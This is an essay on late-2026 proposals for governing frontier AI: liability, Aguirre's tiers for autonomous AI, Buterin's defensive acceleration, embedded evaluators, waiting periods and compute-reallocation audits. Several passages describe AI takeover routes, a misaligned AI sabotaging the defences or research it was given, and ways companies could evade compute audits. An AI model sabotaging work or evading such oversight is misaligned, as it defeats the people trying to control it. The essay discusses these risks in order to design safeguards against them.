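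National law also has limited force abroad. The EU can regulate foreign companies that want to sell in Europe, but no American regulator can stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model's weights. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best American ones. Epoch estimates the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. If the United States blocked a model because criminals could use it for hacking, the criminals might be able to download an equivalent within six to seven months. The block could give defenders time to repair their systems, but it would not remove the danger.

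Amodei proposes that democracies coordinate their rules, share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that an AI-designed disease would spread to members and non-members alike. A closed group would also be unable to see projects outside it, and would have little claim to cooperation from countries that had no part in writing its rules. Ryan would instead start work on verification through the United Nations. These objections are sound, but they weigh less against a coalition that is only a first step, and domestic rules can begin years before any global institution is ready.

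### What compliance costs

Evidence on cost is thin, and much of it comes from the companies. Astral Codex Ten's estimate that the next round of rules might add about 1% is only a guess. Amodei says that when Anthropic gave itself a fixed list of safety requirements, it probably ended up doing 95% of its compliance work on items of little importance and leaving some of the biggest risks off the list. Legislators are much slower to amend a law than a company is to rewrite its own list. This is a good argument for letting a regulator update the tests, though doing so also gives the regulator more discretion to misuse.

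Delay is probably a bigger drawback of safety rules than paperwork. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week postponement "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that delayed all of them would not change their order, but it could reduce their lead over China.

The size of this effect would depend on what the companies could do while they waited. Suppose a regulator takes six weeks to review each finished model. If the developer can work on the next model in the meantime, every release comes six weeks later than it otherwise would, but the delay doesn't grow. If the developer needs approval before it starts training the next model, each generation adds another six weeks. At two generations a year, the developer loses 12 weeks every year, almost as long as the entire American lead by Raschka's estimate. The first rule causes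 much less delay, but does nothing about danger inside the company.

Regulators can also become slow out of habit. In the same essay that proposes an AI regulator, Amodei complains that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail. If an AI agency took even one year to approve a model, its makers would have built much better ones by the time it was released. Such delays would be a poor way to slow development, because companies would keep using the newer models internally unless the law covered that too.

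### Washington after the 2026 elections

The Trump administration has tried repeatedly to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. In an executive order that December, Trump set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would override state AI laws.

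The administration became more cautious after Mythos. It briefly considered government review of the most capable models before release, but the order it issued in June made review voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, now has agreements to examine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Also in June, the government barred non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models.

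ARI goes further, asserting that the administration regularly prevents frontier releases on criteria it has not specified. If so, the United States already has a form of approval before release, but it lacks the published standards and judicial review that would make it predictable. Even someone who dislikes regulation might therefore prefer a statute.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, called AI a "top priority". But Bloomberg reported that on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration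 would veto anything Congress enacted, and that a bipartisan approach was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought Republicans might cooperate because they had seen the consequences of inaction.

The most obvious bargain would give Republicans a single national rule in return for federal safety requirements. Its effect would depend on the strength of those requirements. A federal law that required only disclosure and overrode state laws would cancel Illinois's mandatory outside evaluations and prevent other states from copying them. Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless Congress enacts rules at least as strong as the strongest in its framework. ARI would let companies satisfy equivalent or weaker state rules by complying with the federal ones,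 but would leave states free to demand more. If Congress and the president can't agree, state laws will remain the main binding safety rules for American developers, along with Europe's for those that sell there.

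## Building limited AI and strengthening defences first

Safety rules leave companies free to choose what kind of AI they build, but two other proposals would change that choice. Anthony Aguirre wants developers to build tools instead of independent agents. Vitalik Buterin wants inventors to develop protective technologies faster, so that society can survive an attack by an AI or by someone using one.

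### Where the line would run

Autonomy, generality and intelligence each make an AI system more useful, but Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that systems combining all three are the most dangerous. Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter.

A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks with little human oversight, or if somebody could easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it has a wide scope, handles tasks it wasn't trained for and can learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at whatever it does best or, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is strong only in intelligence, while GPT-4 was strong only in generality.

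| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing that the risk stays within a set limit, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
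| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited until states agree to lift the cap |

The caps are 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system. They are meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and would still allow a lot of AI below that level. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs at most 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run at the speed of human thought. On that estimate, the second cap would let 10,000 copies work together, compared with about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July swarm.

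Since a new agency would take years to set up, Aguirre would start with liability. The developer of a tier 3 system would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if nobody could prove the developer was careless, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, small or reliably controllable. This approach works well when the boundary is hard to define, because a developer unsure which side its product falls on has a reason to stay well clear of the line.

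AI systems have advanced since March 2025, though, and by these definitions the best agents of 2026, such as OpenAI's automated research intern, probably belong in tier 3 already. Nobody can yet give the guarantee that tier 3 requires, so a rule that would once have shaped future products would now take existing ones off the market. Aguirre warns that a system is extremely hard to withdraw once people use it.

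### Drug discovery with tools

Suppose a company wants a molecule that blocks a protein involved in a disease. A narrow model like AlphaFold predicts the protein's shape. Aguirre estimates that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4. Other narrow models propose molecules that might fit and predict which would be toxic. A general model that can't act by itself reads the literature and suggests experiments, and chemists decide which ones to run. All of these models fall in tier 1 or 2.

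What the company couldn't do without a tier 3 licence is hand the whole job to one agent that picks the target, designs the molecules, instructs the laboratory robots and starts the next round with no one signing off. That agent would probably be faster, but patients might notice less of the difference than the company would, because regulation takes so long. Suppose discovery takes four years today, on top of Amodei's seven to eight for regulation. If tools cut discovery to two years and an agent to one, the total falls from about 11.5 years to 9.5 with tools and 8.5 with the agent. (The discovery times are invented for illustration.)

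The loss would be larger if human researchers could not find some cures however good their tools were. Aguirre thinks the world would lose "surprisingly little" overall but accepts that curing all diseases would take longer, which he calls a real drawback. He answers that people can wait for a safe superintelligence and almost everyone will still benefit. That is roughly true if the wait is ten years, during which about 7.5% of the world's population would die at the present rate, but not if it is 50 years, because more than half the people now alive would die before it ended. But tools that sped up medicine enough to slow ageing would make a long wait much less harmful, as Bostrom's figures imply.

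Narrow tools can also be dangerous. A model that predicts toxicity could help someone look for poisons. Aguirre would probably put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive.

### How a tool becomes an agent

Customers want agents. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic. Users of Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In the drug example, a company that stopped waiting for its chemists' approval could run more experiments than its competitors.

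Liability discourages risk-taking, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the firm's own expected loss is only $10 billion, so it may go ahead when it shouldn't. Liability also couldn't be enforced after human extinction. Personal penalties for executives help a little, but Aguirre agrees that liability is ultimately the wrong mechanism for risks on this scale, which is why the plan also includes licences. Those licences would need to cover a company's internal use of agents as well as its products.

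The technical problem is harder, because a programmer can turn a passive model into an agent with a short program that asks the model for the next step, carries it out, reports the result and asks again. Aguirre admits in a note that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous, and that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others. He suggests training models to plan badly, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. A longer-term hope is to prove mathematically that a system has some property, such as that a person can always shut it down.

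Deliberately weakening a model's ability to plan would make it worse at much of what customers pay for, including programming. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for people using it as an agent, but once the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model to remove its restrictions. Tool AI therefore needs strict limits on open-weight releases, and other countries need to adopt them too, or users will download their agents from abroad. Aguirre asks for both. So the proposal would need much the same international enforcement as other halts, but it would stop only one kind of AI and give up fewer of the benefits.

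### Defensive acceleration

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, worries that any authority strong enough to hold back dangerous technology might itself become the danger. His *d/acc* (2025) therefore proposes "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up inventions that make defence easier relative to attack, without giving more power to a central authority. These inventions should protect people even if the wrong humans or AIs are in charge.

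An imagined pandemic in 2042 shows how this might work. Officials monitor sewage for new viruses. Within a day of scientists reading the virus's genes, pocket air testers can detect it, and within weeks instructions are available for making a vaccine in ordinary medical facilities. Most buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people wear masks when their tester beeps and stay at home if infected, and the outbreak dies away.

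Partial defences can do this because their effects multiply, so no single measure has to work very well. Suppose each case would normally infect three people. If filtered air halves that, each infects 1.5. If 60% of people also follow the advice, and following it makes them 60% less likely to pass on the virus, the average drops to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks.

Much of this work earns little money because the benefits go to everyone. Buterin wants new ways to fund such projects, and suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to cause a catastrophe. Liability would give hospitals, laboratories and data centres a reason to pay for their own security, though it would be hard on a small owner whose supplier sold it faulty software.

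### Proofs that software is safe

AI has lately done most for defence in software. Programmers usually look for flaws by running a program on many inputs to see whether it crashes, but this can miss an input that an attacker later finds. Formal verification instead proves that a program has a stated property for every permitted input. Someone has to specify the property and describe exactly how the processor behaves, and a small trusted program then checks each step of the proof. Until recently, formal verification took experts years, so few projects used it.

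Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, software that other programs reuse. The proofs took a few weeks and cover 239 entry points where existing tests feed in data, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). At each point, no input under 64 megabytes can crash the program or cause a memory error. The guarantee assumes a simplified program on one type of chip, and the libraries may have bugs elsewhere.

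In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026) proved stronger properties of the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. One is forward secrecy, which means that a thief who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. The researchers' AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. To accept the result, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, one for every 250 lines of proof.

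That ratio helps defenders use an AI's work without trusting the AI, because the checker rejects a faulty proof even if a misaligned model wrote it. They still have to trust the specification, which may leave out something important. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about the method but points out that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

Attackers gain from AI too, and most existing software has not been formally verified. In May, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* that Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects, 6,202 of them probably serious. Checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck. If open-weight models trail the leading models in hacking by six to seven months, as Epoch estimates, maintainers would have to deal with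 about 30 of the probably serious flaws a day to get through them all before attackers could download a similar tool.

Anthropic expects defenders to benefit more in the long run but says attackers could gain first if companies release such models carelessly. It gave Mythos to selected companies and open-source developers before anyone else. Secure software therefore depends partly on release rules that give defenders access first.

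### Where defence may lose

Biology has no equivalent of a proof checker, and defenders can't fix a vulnerability in eight billion people overnight. An attacker needs only one pathogen that works. Defenders then have to detect it, make enough vaccine or protective equipment, and persuade people to use it. With all the precautions assumed in the calculation above, each case of a virus as contagious as measles would still infect 4.8 people, down from about 15. Defenders would have to cut transmission by more than 93% to stop it.

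In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin replies that pessimists give the new powers to only one side. In one ending of the *AI 2027* scenario, AI kills everyone. But the scenario also has AI able to cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, and a civilisation that could do this should have far better protection against disease. Buterin agrees that today's world could not put many of the countermeasures in place soon, but says the scenario does not assume today's world.

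This is a fair criticism of the scenario, but it is less reassuring about the years before such a civilisation exists. AI could help someone design a pathogen as soon as a capable enough model is available, whereas air filters and vaccine factories have to be built and installed. The attack may therefore be possible several years before most of the defences are in place. Governments could shorten that period by starting to install the filters now, since these need no advanced AI.

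Buterin lists three ways an AI might take over (hacking computers, releasing a plague and manipulating people) and matches each with a kind of defence. The plan's deeper weakness against a misaligned superintelligence is that if AI designs those defences, it could do the work badly on purpose. Using several competing AIs would help only if they didn't share the same faults, and they might, because companies train their models with similar methods on similar data. People can check a proof quickly and an air filter fairly quickly, but a new vaccine takes longer to test.

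An AI also wouldn't have to break in if people had already given it access. Companies that let AI run their computers, write their code and manage their money have made it an insider, and most security is designed to keep outsiders out. Aguirre expects people to grant power to superhuman AI if it doesn't take it. Stronger defences would still have made July's attack on Hugging Face harder, and they raise, up to a point, the level of ability at which a misaligned system becomes catastrophic.

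### Buying time for the defences

The objection Buterin found most compelling is that society could build all these protections if it had 50 years, but superintelligence may be only about five years away. His first response is liability for the people who use, deploy and develop AI. If that were not enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies renewed their permission every week. One renewal would cover every chip, so a government could not quietly exempt its own military, and Buterin considers militaries the most likely source of a disaster.

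He calls both measures stopgaps, because a computation that needs a supercomputer now may run on a laptop five years later. Although the plan is named for acceleration, it still needs a way to slow development, which has to be built into the chips before an emergency.

The two proposals are mostly compatible. Buterin also prefers AI tools to highly autonomous agents, and Aguirre wants a national programme to rewrite software in verifiably secure form. They disagree about openness. Buterin wants important technology to be open so that no central authority controls it, while Aguirre wants strong restrictions on public release because users can remove a model's safeguards. A government could publish the air-tester designs, vaccine methods and security proofs while keeping the most capable general models closed. It would then have to supervise the few companies that held those models, and this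 arrangement would concentrate power in the way Buterin wants to avoid.

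## Slowing the leading companies within one country

Air filters, vaccine factories and verified software all take time to put in place. A government could gain some of that time by slowing the few companies that build the most capable models. The companies would keep advancing, which a halt would not allow, but each advance would arrive later, so researchers would have longer to prepare for it.

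How much time a slowdown gains depends on how fast the companies would otherwise go. METR found in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, so a limit that halved Anthropic's speed would only return it to its 2025 pace. METR's researchers believe that much of the speed-up comes from AI helping with the work (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Several pacing proposals therefore restrict the use of AI in research but not its use by customers.

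### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked only that the American government back international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they promised nothing about their own work.

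They reasoned that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which AI capabilities could advance faster than people can understand or control them. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to coordinate a slowdown among all of them.

The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Some went further in personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival required a coordinated slowdown. The request was so modest that people who would disagree about any actual limit could all sign it, so the signatures are weak evidence of support for a limit.

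A week later Lifland and colleagues argued that the government could order American companies to slow down without waiting for new tools. They wrote that it could do so with almost no preparation, though preparation would make the slowdown more effective, with fewer drawbacks. Their crudest option is a temporary pause during which companies might have to use all their compute to serve customers.

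### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay proposed a three-step plan. First, each leading company would give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

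Next, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not insist on this order. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Embedded evaluators let outsiders check whether a company has slowed down, and the later steps would depend on those checks. The evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves.

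According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, all heads of rival companies, approved within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. The four approved of a slower pace in general, which did not commit them to a particular speed.

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, which is close to Amodei's first step. They did not pledge to go slower, at least according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), which summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project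 optimism and police yourselves."

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has already published hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as an admission that a long report can be incomplete.

METR published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October. The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, who have company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. METR publishes its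 own conclusions. Anthropic can require it to remove non-public information, but METR may disclose that it has removed something and whether any finding depends heavily on the removed information.

METR published its first findings under this arrangement on 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Without this review, readers of Anthropic's report would not have learned that informed outsiders doubted the company's judgement about the threshold. However, the review came out 16 weeks after 15 July, and a regulator who wanted to hold back a new model would need an answer much sooner.

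In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered with a flat no in September. Gyges argues that METR is too small for the job, has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away, and is too close to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

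METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public is some evidence against the charge that it is dependent. The objection that it lacks legal authority is stronger. The law lets bank supervisors stay in a bank without the bank's consent. A statute could give AI evaluators the same authority, and Amodei has asked for one. A government would also need other evaluators to choose from, because a statute would not make METR larger or weaken its personal ties to the companies.

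### A waiting period for new models

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, allow outside testing, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and it would set a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

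Companies have used AI for years to write routine code and filter data, so a ban on all AI help with AI research would be impractical. Amodei would instead make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work. Lifland and colleagues had already suggested a much stricter rule, under which companies could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

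Research would continue during the wait with older models, so the delay is shorter than the waiting period. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of W days sets the company back by

W × (1 − 1/s) days.

The table applies this to each proposal. Its last column shows how many times a year a model could build its successor if training took no time.

| Waiting period | Setback if the new model makes research 25% faster | Setback if twice as fast | Setback if ten times as fast | Most AI-built generations a year |
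|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's trial) | 3 days | 7 days | 13 days | 26 |
| 60 days (Amodei's proposed law, low end) | 12 days | 30 days | 54 days | 6 |
| 90 days (Amodei's proposed law, high end) | 18 days | 45 days | 81 days | 4 |
| 270 days (Lifland and colleagues) | 54 days | 135 days | 243 days | 1.4 |

The rule has the advantage of restricting a company little while AI is only a modest help to researchers, and more as self-improvement speeds up. But a cap of 26 generations a year is too high to restrict companies much.

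Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a similar calculation. If six more generations of Claude would put AI beyond human control, and all progress stopped during each wait, Anthropic's 14-day waits would delay the loss of control by 84 days. Häggström calls both assumptions optimistic, and if each new model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be only 42 days. Under the same optimistic assumptions, Amodei's proposed law would delay it by 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that he said in September could make a large difference. Almost all the benefit therefore depends on the law being passed.

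Even a short wait could also help catch a misaligned model before it works on AI research, where it could sabotage the work or train its successor to share its aims. Evaluators given two weeks with the model might notice something wrong, provided they worked much faster than METR did in its first review.

Companies could also evade the rule by training a series of slightly better models, none of them "significantly" more capable than the one before. An agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the most recent one that completed its waiting period.

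### Capping training runs and pausing after failed tests

A cap on the size of training runs is simpler. It would limit the number of operations a company could use to train a model, and inspectors would have relatively little to check. But a fixed cap would stop only the progress that comes from larger runs. Larger runs have multiplied effective compute by about five a year, and Epoch AI's best guess is that better methods have multiplied it by another ten. Together, that is 5.6 doublings a year. A cap would leave the 3.3 doublings that come from better methods, so progress would slow by about 40%. It might slow further, because researchers find many new methods by experimenting at larger scales.

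Other schemes slow companies down only when there is evidence of danger. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed one in 2023 called "coordinated pausing". If a company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the company pauses some of its work and notifies the other developers, which pause similar work. All of them resume once they have adequate safeguards. Because the others pause too, a company that reports a failed test would not fall behind.

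Amodei's capability thresholds would apply to each company's models separately, so one company could be held back while a rival with better safeguards went ahead. This rewards good safety work more than coordinated pausing does, but it also gives a company with weak safeguards more reason to avoid the test or dispute its result. Both schemes need a measure of capability that companies can't easily manipulate. Amodei credits OpenAI with a new measure based on perplexity, which is roughly how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

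### Moving compute to other work

A government could instead limit how much compute companies use to make models more capable. After OpenAI restricted Astra in August, most of the freed compute went to other models, so a limit on one model may barely slow a company. A limit on all capability research would avoid this problem. Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities.

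Two members of the same group, Dean and Larsen, worked out how to check such a rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Their method starts with a log of everything a company's chips do. Each entry records the chip-hours used and who or what started the job. For research jobs, the log also keeps the code and datasets, with links to any agents or further jobs they launched, so that an auditor can trace work back to its origin.

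AI systems and people then convert different kinds of chip into a common unit and sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Running a model for customers does not normally count as capability work, but it does if the company trains on the results. The company publishes the share of computing used for each category, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method and an estimate of the error, and an outside auditor verifies the shares.

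Dean and Larsen illustrate what a slowdown might look like in these disclosures.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Everything else, such as misuse detection, safety research and idle chips | 15% | 29% |

In this example, capability research loses 70% of its compute, but the company has more than twice as much compute to sell. Reallocation therefore costs the company much less than switching chips off, as long as customers want the extra service. Progress would probably slow by less than 70%, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first.

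A limit on the share also weakens as companies grow. If a company's total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI computing power have, then in about 16 months 20% of its compute would be as much as 66% is today. A regulator who wanted a lasting slowdown would have to keep lowering the share or limit the absolute amount.

### Could an auditor catch a cheat?

The company would also publish descriptions of, say, 30 projects that it classed as non-capability work, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute classed this way really went to capability research, the chance that the sample included at least one mislabelled project would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45% in one report and 84% over three reports. The samples would expose the cheating only if readers could recognise capability research from the company's own description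 of it.

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company under a real limit would have strong reasons to evade it. They estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%, which is nearly a third more than it reported but still far below 66%. Because the 6% figure is an estimate of how well such auditing would work, a government should leave a margin when it sets the limit.

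Dean and Larsen worry most about two kinds of evasion, using compute outside the company and labelling capability research as something else. Neither requires a deliberate lie. A manager whose project is near the line will tend to choose the convenient label, and many such small choices could add up. Auditors would also find gaps in the log where customers' contracts forbid the company to keep their data. A friendly outside firm with such a contract could do capability research for the company, and the log would record it as ordinary sales.

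False reports would need serious penalties. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety policies that California's SB 53 requires, but that law's fines are small, so they want to move the disclosures into financial reports or a stronger law as soon as possible. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so it already has investors who could sue over misleading figures.

### What counts as capability research

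Some work makes models both safer and more useful. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, helps keep it under control and also gives the company a better product. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities work, and they count anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This closes a loophole, but under a 20% limit the most practical safety research would compete for compute with the work that regulators want to slow.

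Lifland and colleagues would avoid the distinction by letting a company count a project towards its safety quota only if it published all the code and results, with limited exceptions. The company would then have little reason to hide a valuable advance in such a project, because its competitors would get it too. But any valuable advance published this way would also reach developers in other countries.

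In the long run, Lifland and colleagues would prefer to cap the risk itself and let companies choose how to stay below the cap. A company that adopted a safer but much less efficient method would be allowed to do other things in return. As an example, they give a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month, judged by outside assessors. One company that used its full allowance would run a risk of more than 11% in a year, so even a limit that sounds strict could permit a lot of danger. Lifland and colleagues accept that the judgements would be subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse them.

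### When competitors agree to slow down

A company can slow down on its own without breaking competition law, but companies that agree with one another to slow down might break it, because American law treats agreements between competitors to limit output very severely. Arguing that the agreement protects public safety may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, and rejected its argument that such competition would lead to dangerous work.

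On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. To win, the subscribers would have to prove an agreement existed. Executives can endorse the same idea without agreeing to act on it, and competitors may legally behave alike if each decides for itself. American law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government to act.

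More specific promises carry more legal risk. Häggström complains that Amodei won't adopt the 60-to-90-day wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. But the subscribers say companies have already exchanged such guarantees. Coordinated pausing would be risky for the same reason if companies arranged it among themselves.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover safety talks, according to the Associated Press, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, most of the competition experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough to let companies share test results or agree on safety standards. A statute would be a much safer way to limit speed, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement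 with each other.

### Companies outside the scheme

Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a developer just behind it could continue at full speed until it caught up. This is tolerable if the law covers any company that reaches a certain capability. A fixed list of companies would be worse, because investors and researchers could move to a company that was not on it.

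The limits would never apply to foreign developers, however capable they became, although those developers might also slow down if they had less to copy from American companies. A multinational could move its capability research to a data centre abroad, so an American law would have to cover everything a company and its affiliates do, wherever the chips are. Auditors would need access to those sites.

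### What has changed so far

Anthropic has now done more than it promised in September. Besides admitting evaluators and adopting the 14-day wait, it has postponed the first stage of training its next model. Over 100 employees are moving to safety work (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026), including, according to Parekh, several of the company's most senior leaders of capability research. The delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Anthropic describes these steps as experiments, so it could drop any of them.

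The six-week postponement is small compared with the recent acceleration. A company working at twice its 2025 speed makes two years' worth of progress, at the 2025 rate, in one year. A complete six-week halt would reduce that to about 1.8 years, and Anthropic delayed only one stage of training, so other capability work could continue. Investors do not seem to have minded, as Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement.

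People doubted the company's sincerity before either essay appeared. In June, when Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing down, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that by late November the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies.

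Häggström had compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading the second essay, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. He wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. People who take the danger seriously disagree about this. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has argued against it, while Buterin and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz have criticised Alexander's argument.

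Amodei rejects stopping because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and because he believes it can be built safely. He also thinks a leading company can move the others towards better practices. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the benefit doesn't justify the acceleration, since rivals follow Anthropic towards superintelligence as well as towards safety standards that he considers far too low.

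These measures have gained very little time, as critics say, but they may be more useful as practice for a law on pacing. To keep its 14-day promise, Anthropic has to separate research that improves capabilities from research that does not, and any such law would require every company to do the same. But the prospects for such a law are poor. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Anthropic says it will extend its own delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work by January.

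## Slowing across borders and deciding when to resume

American limits on the speed of AI development would not bind Chinese developers, so Amodei wants governments to reach an agreement next, as do Lifland and colleagues. Such an agreement could stop development altogether, or let it continue slowly and set conditions for each advance. Setting conditions is harder, because governments that don't trust each other would have to agree on when a more powerful system was safe enough to build.

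### Plan A, step by step

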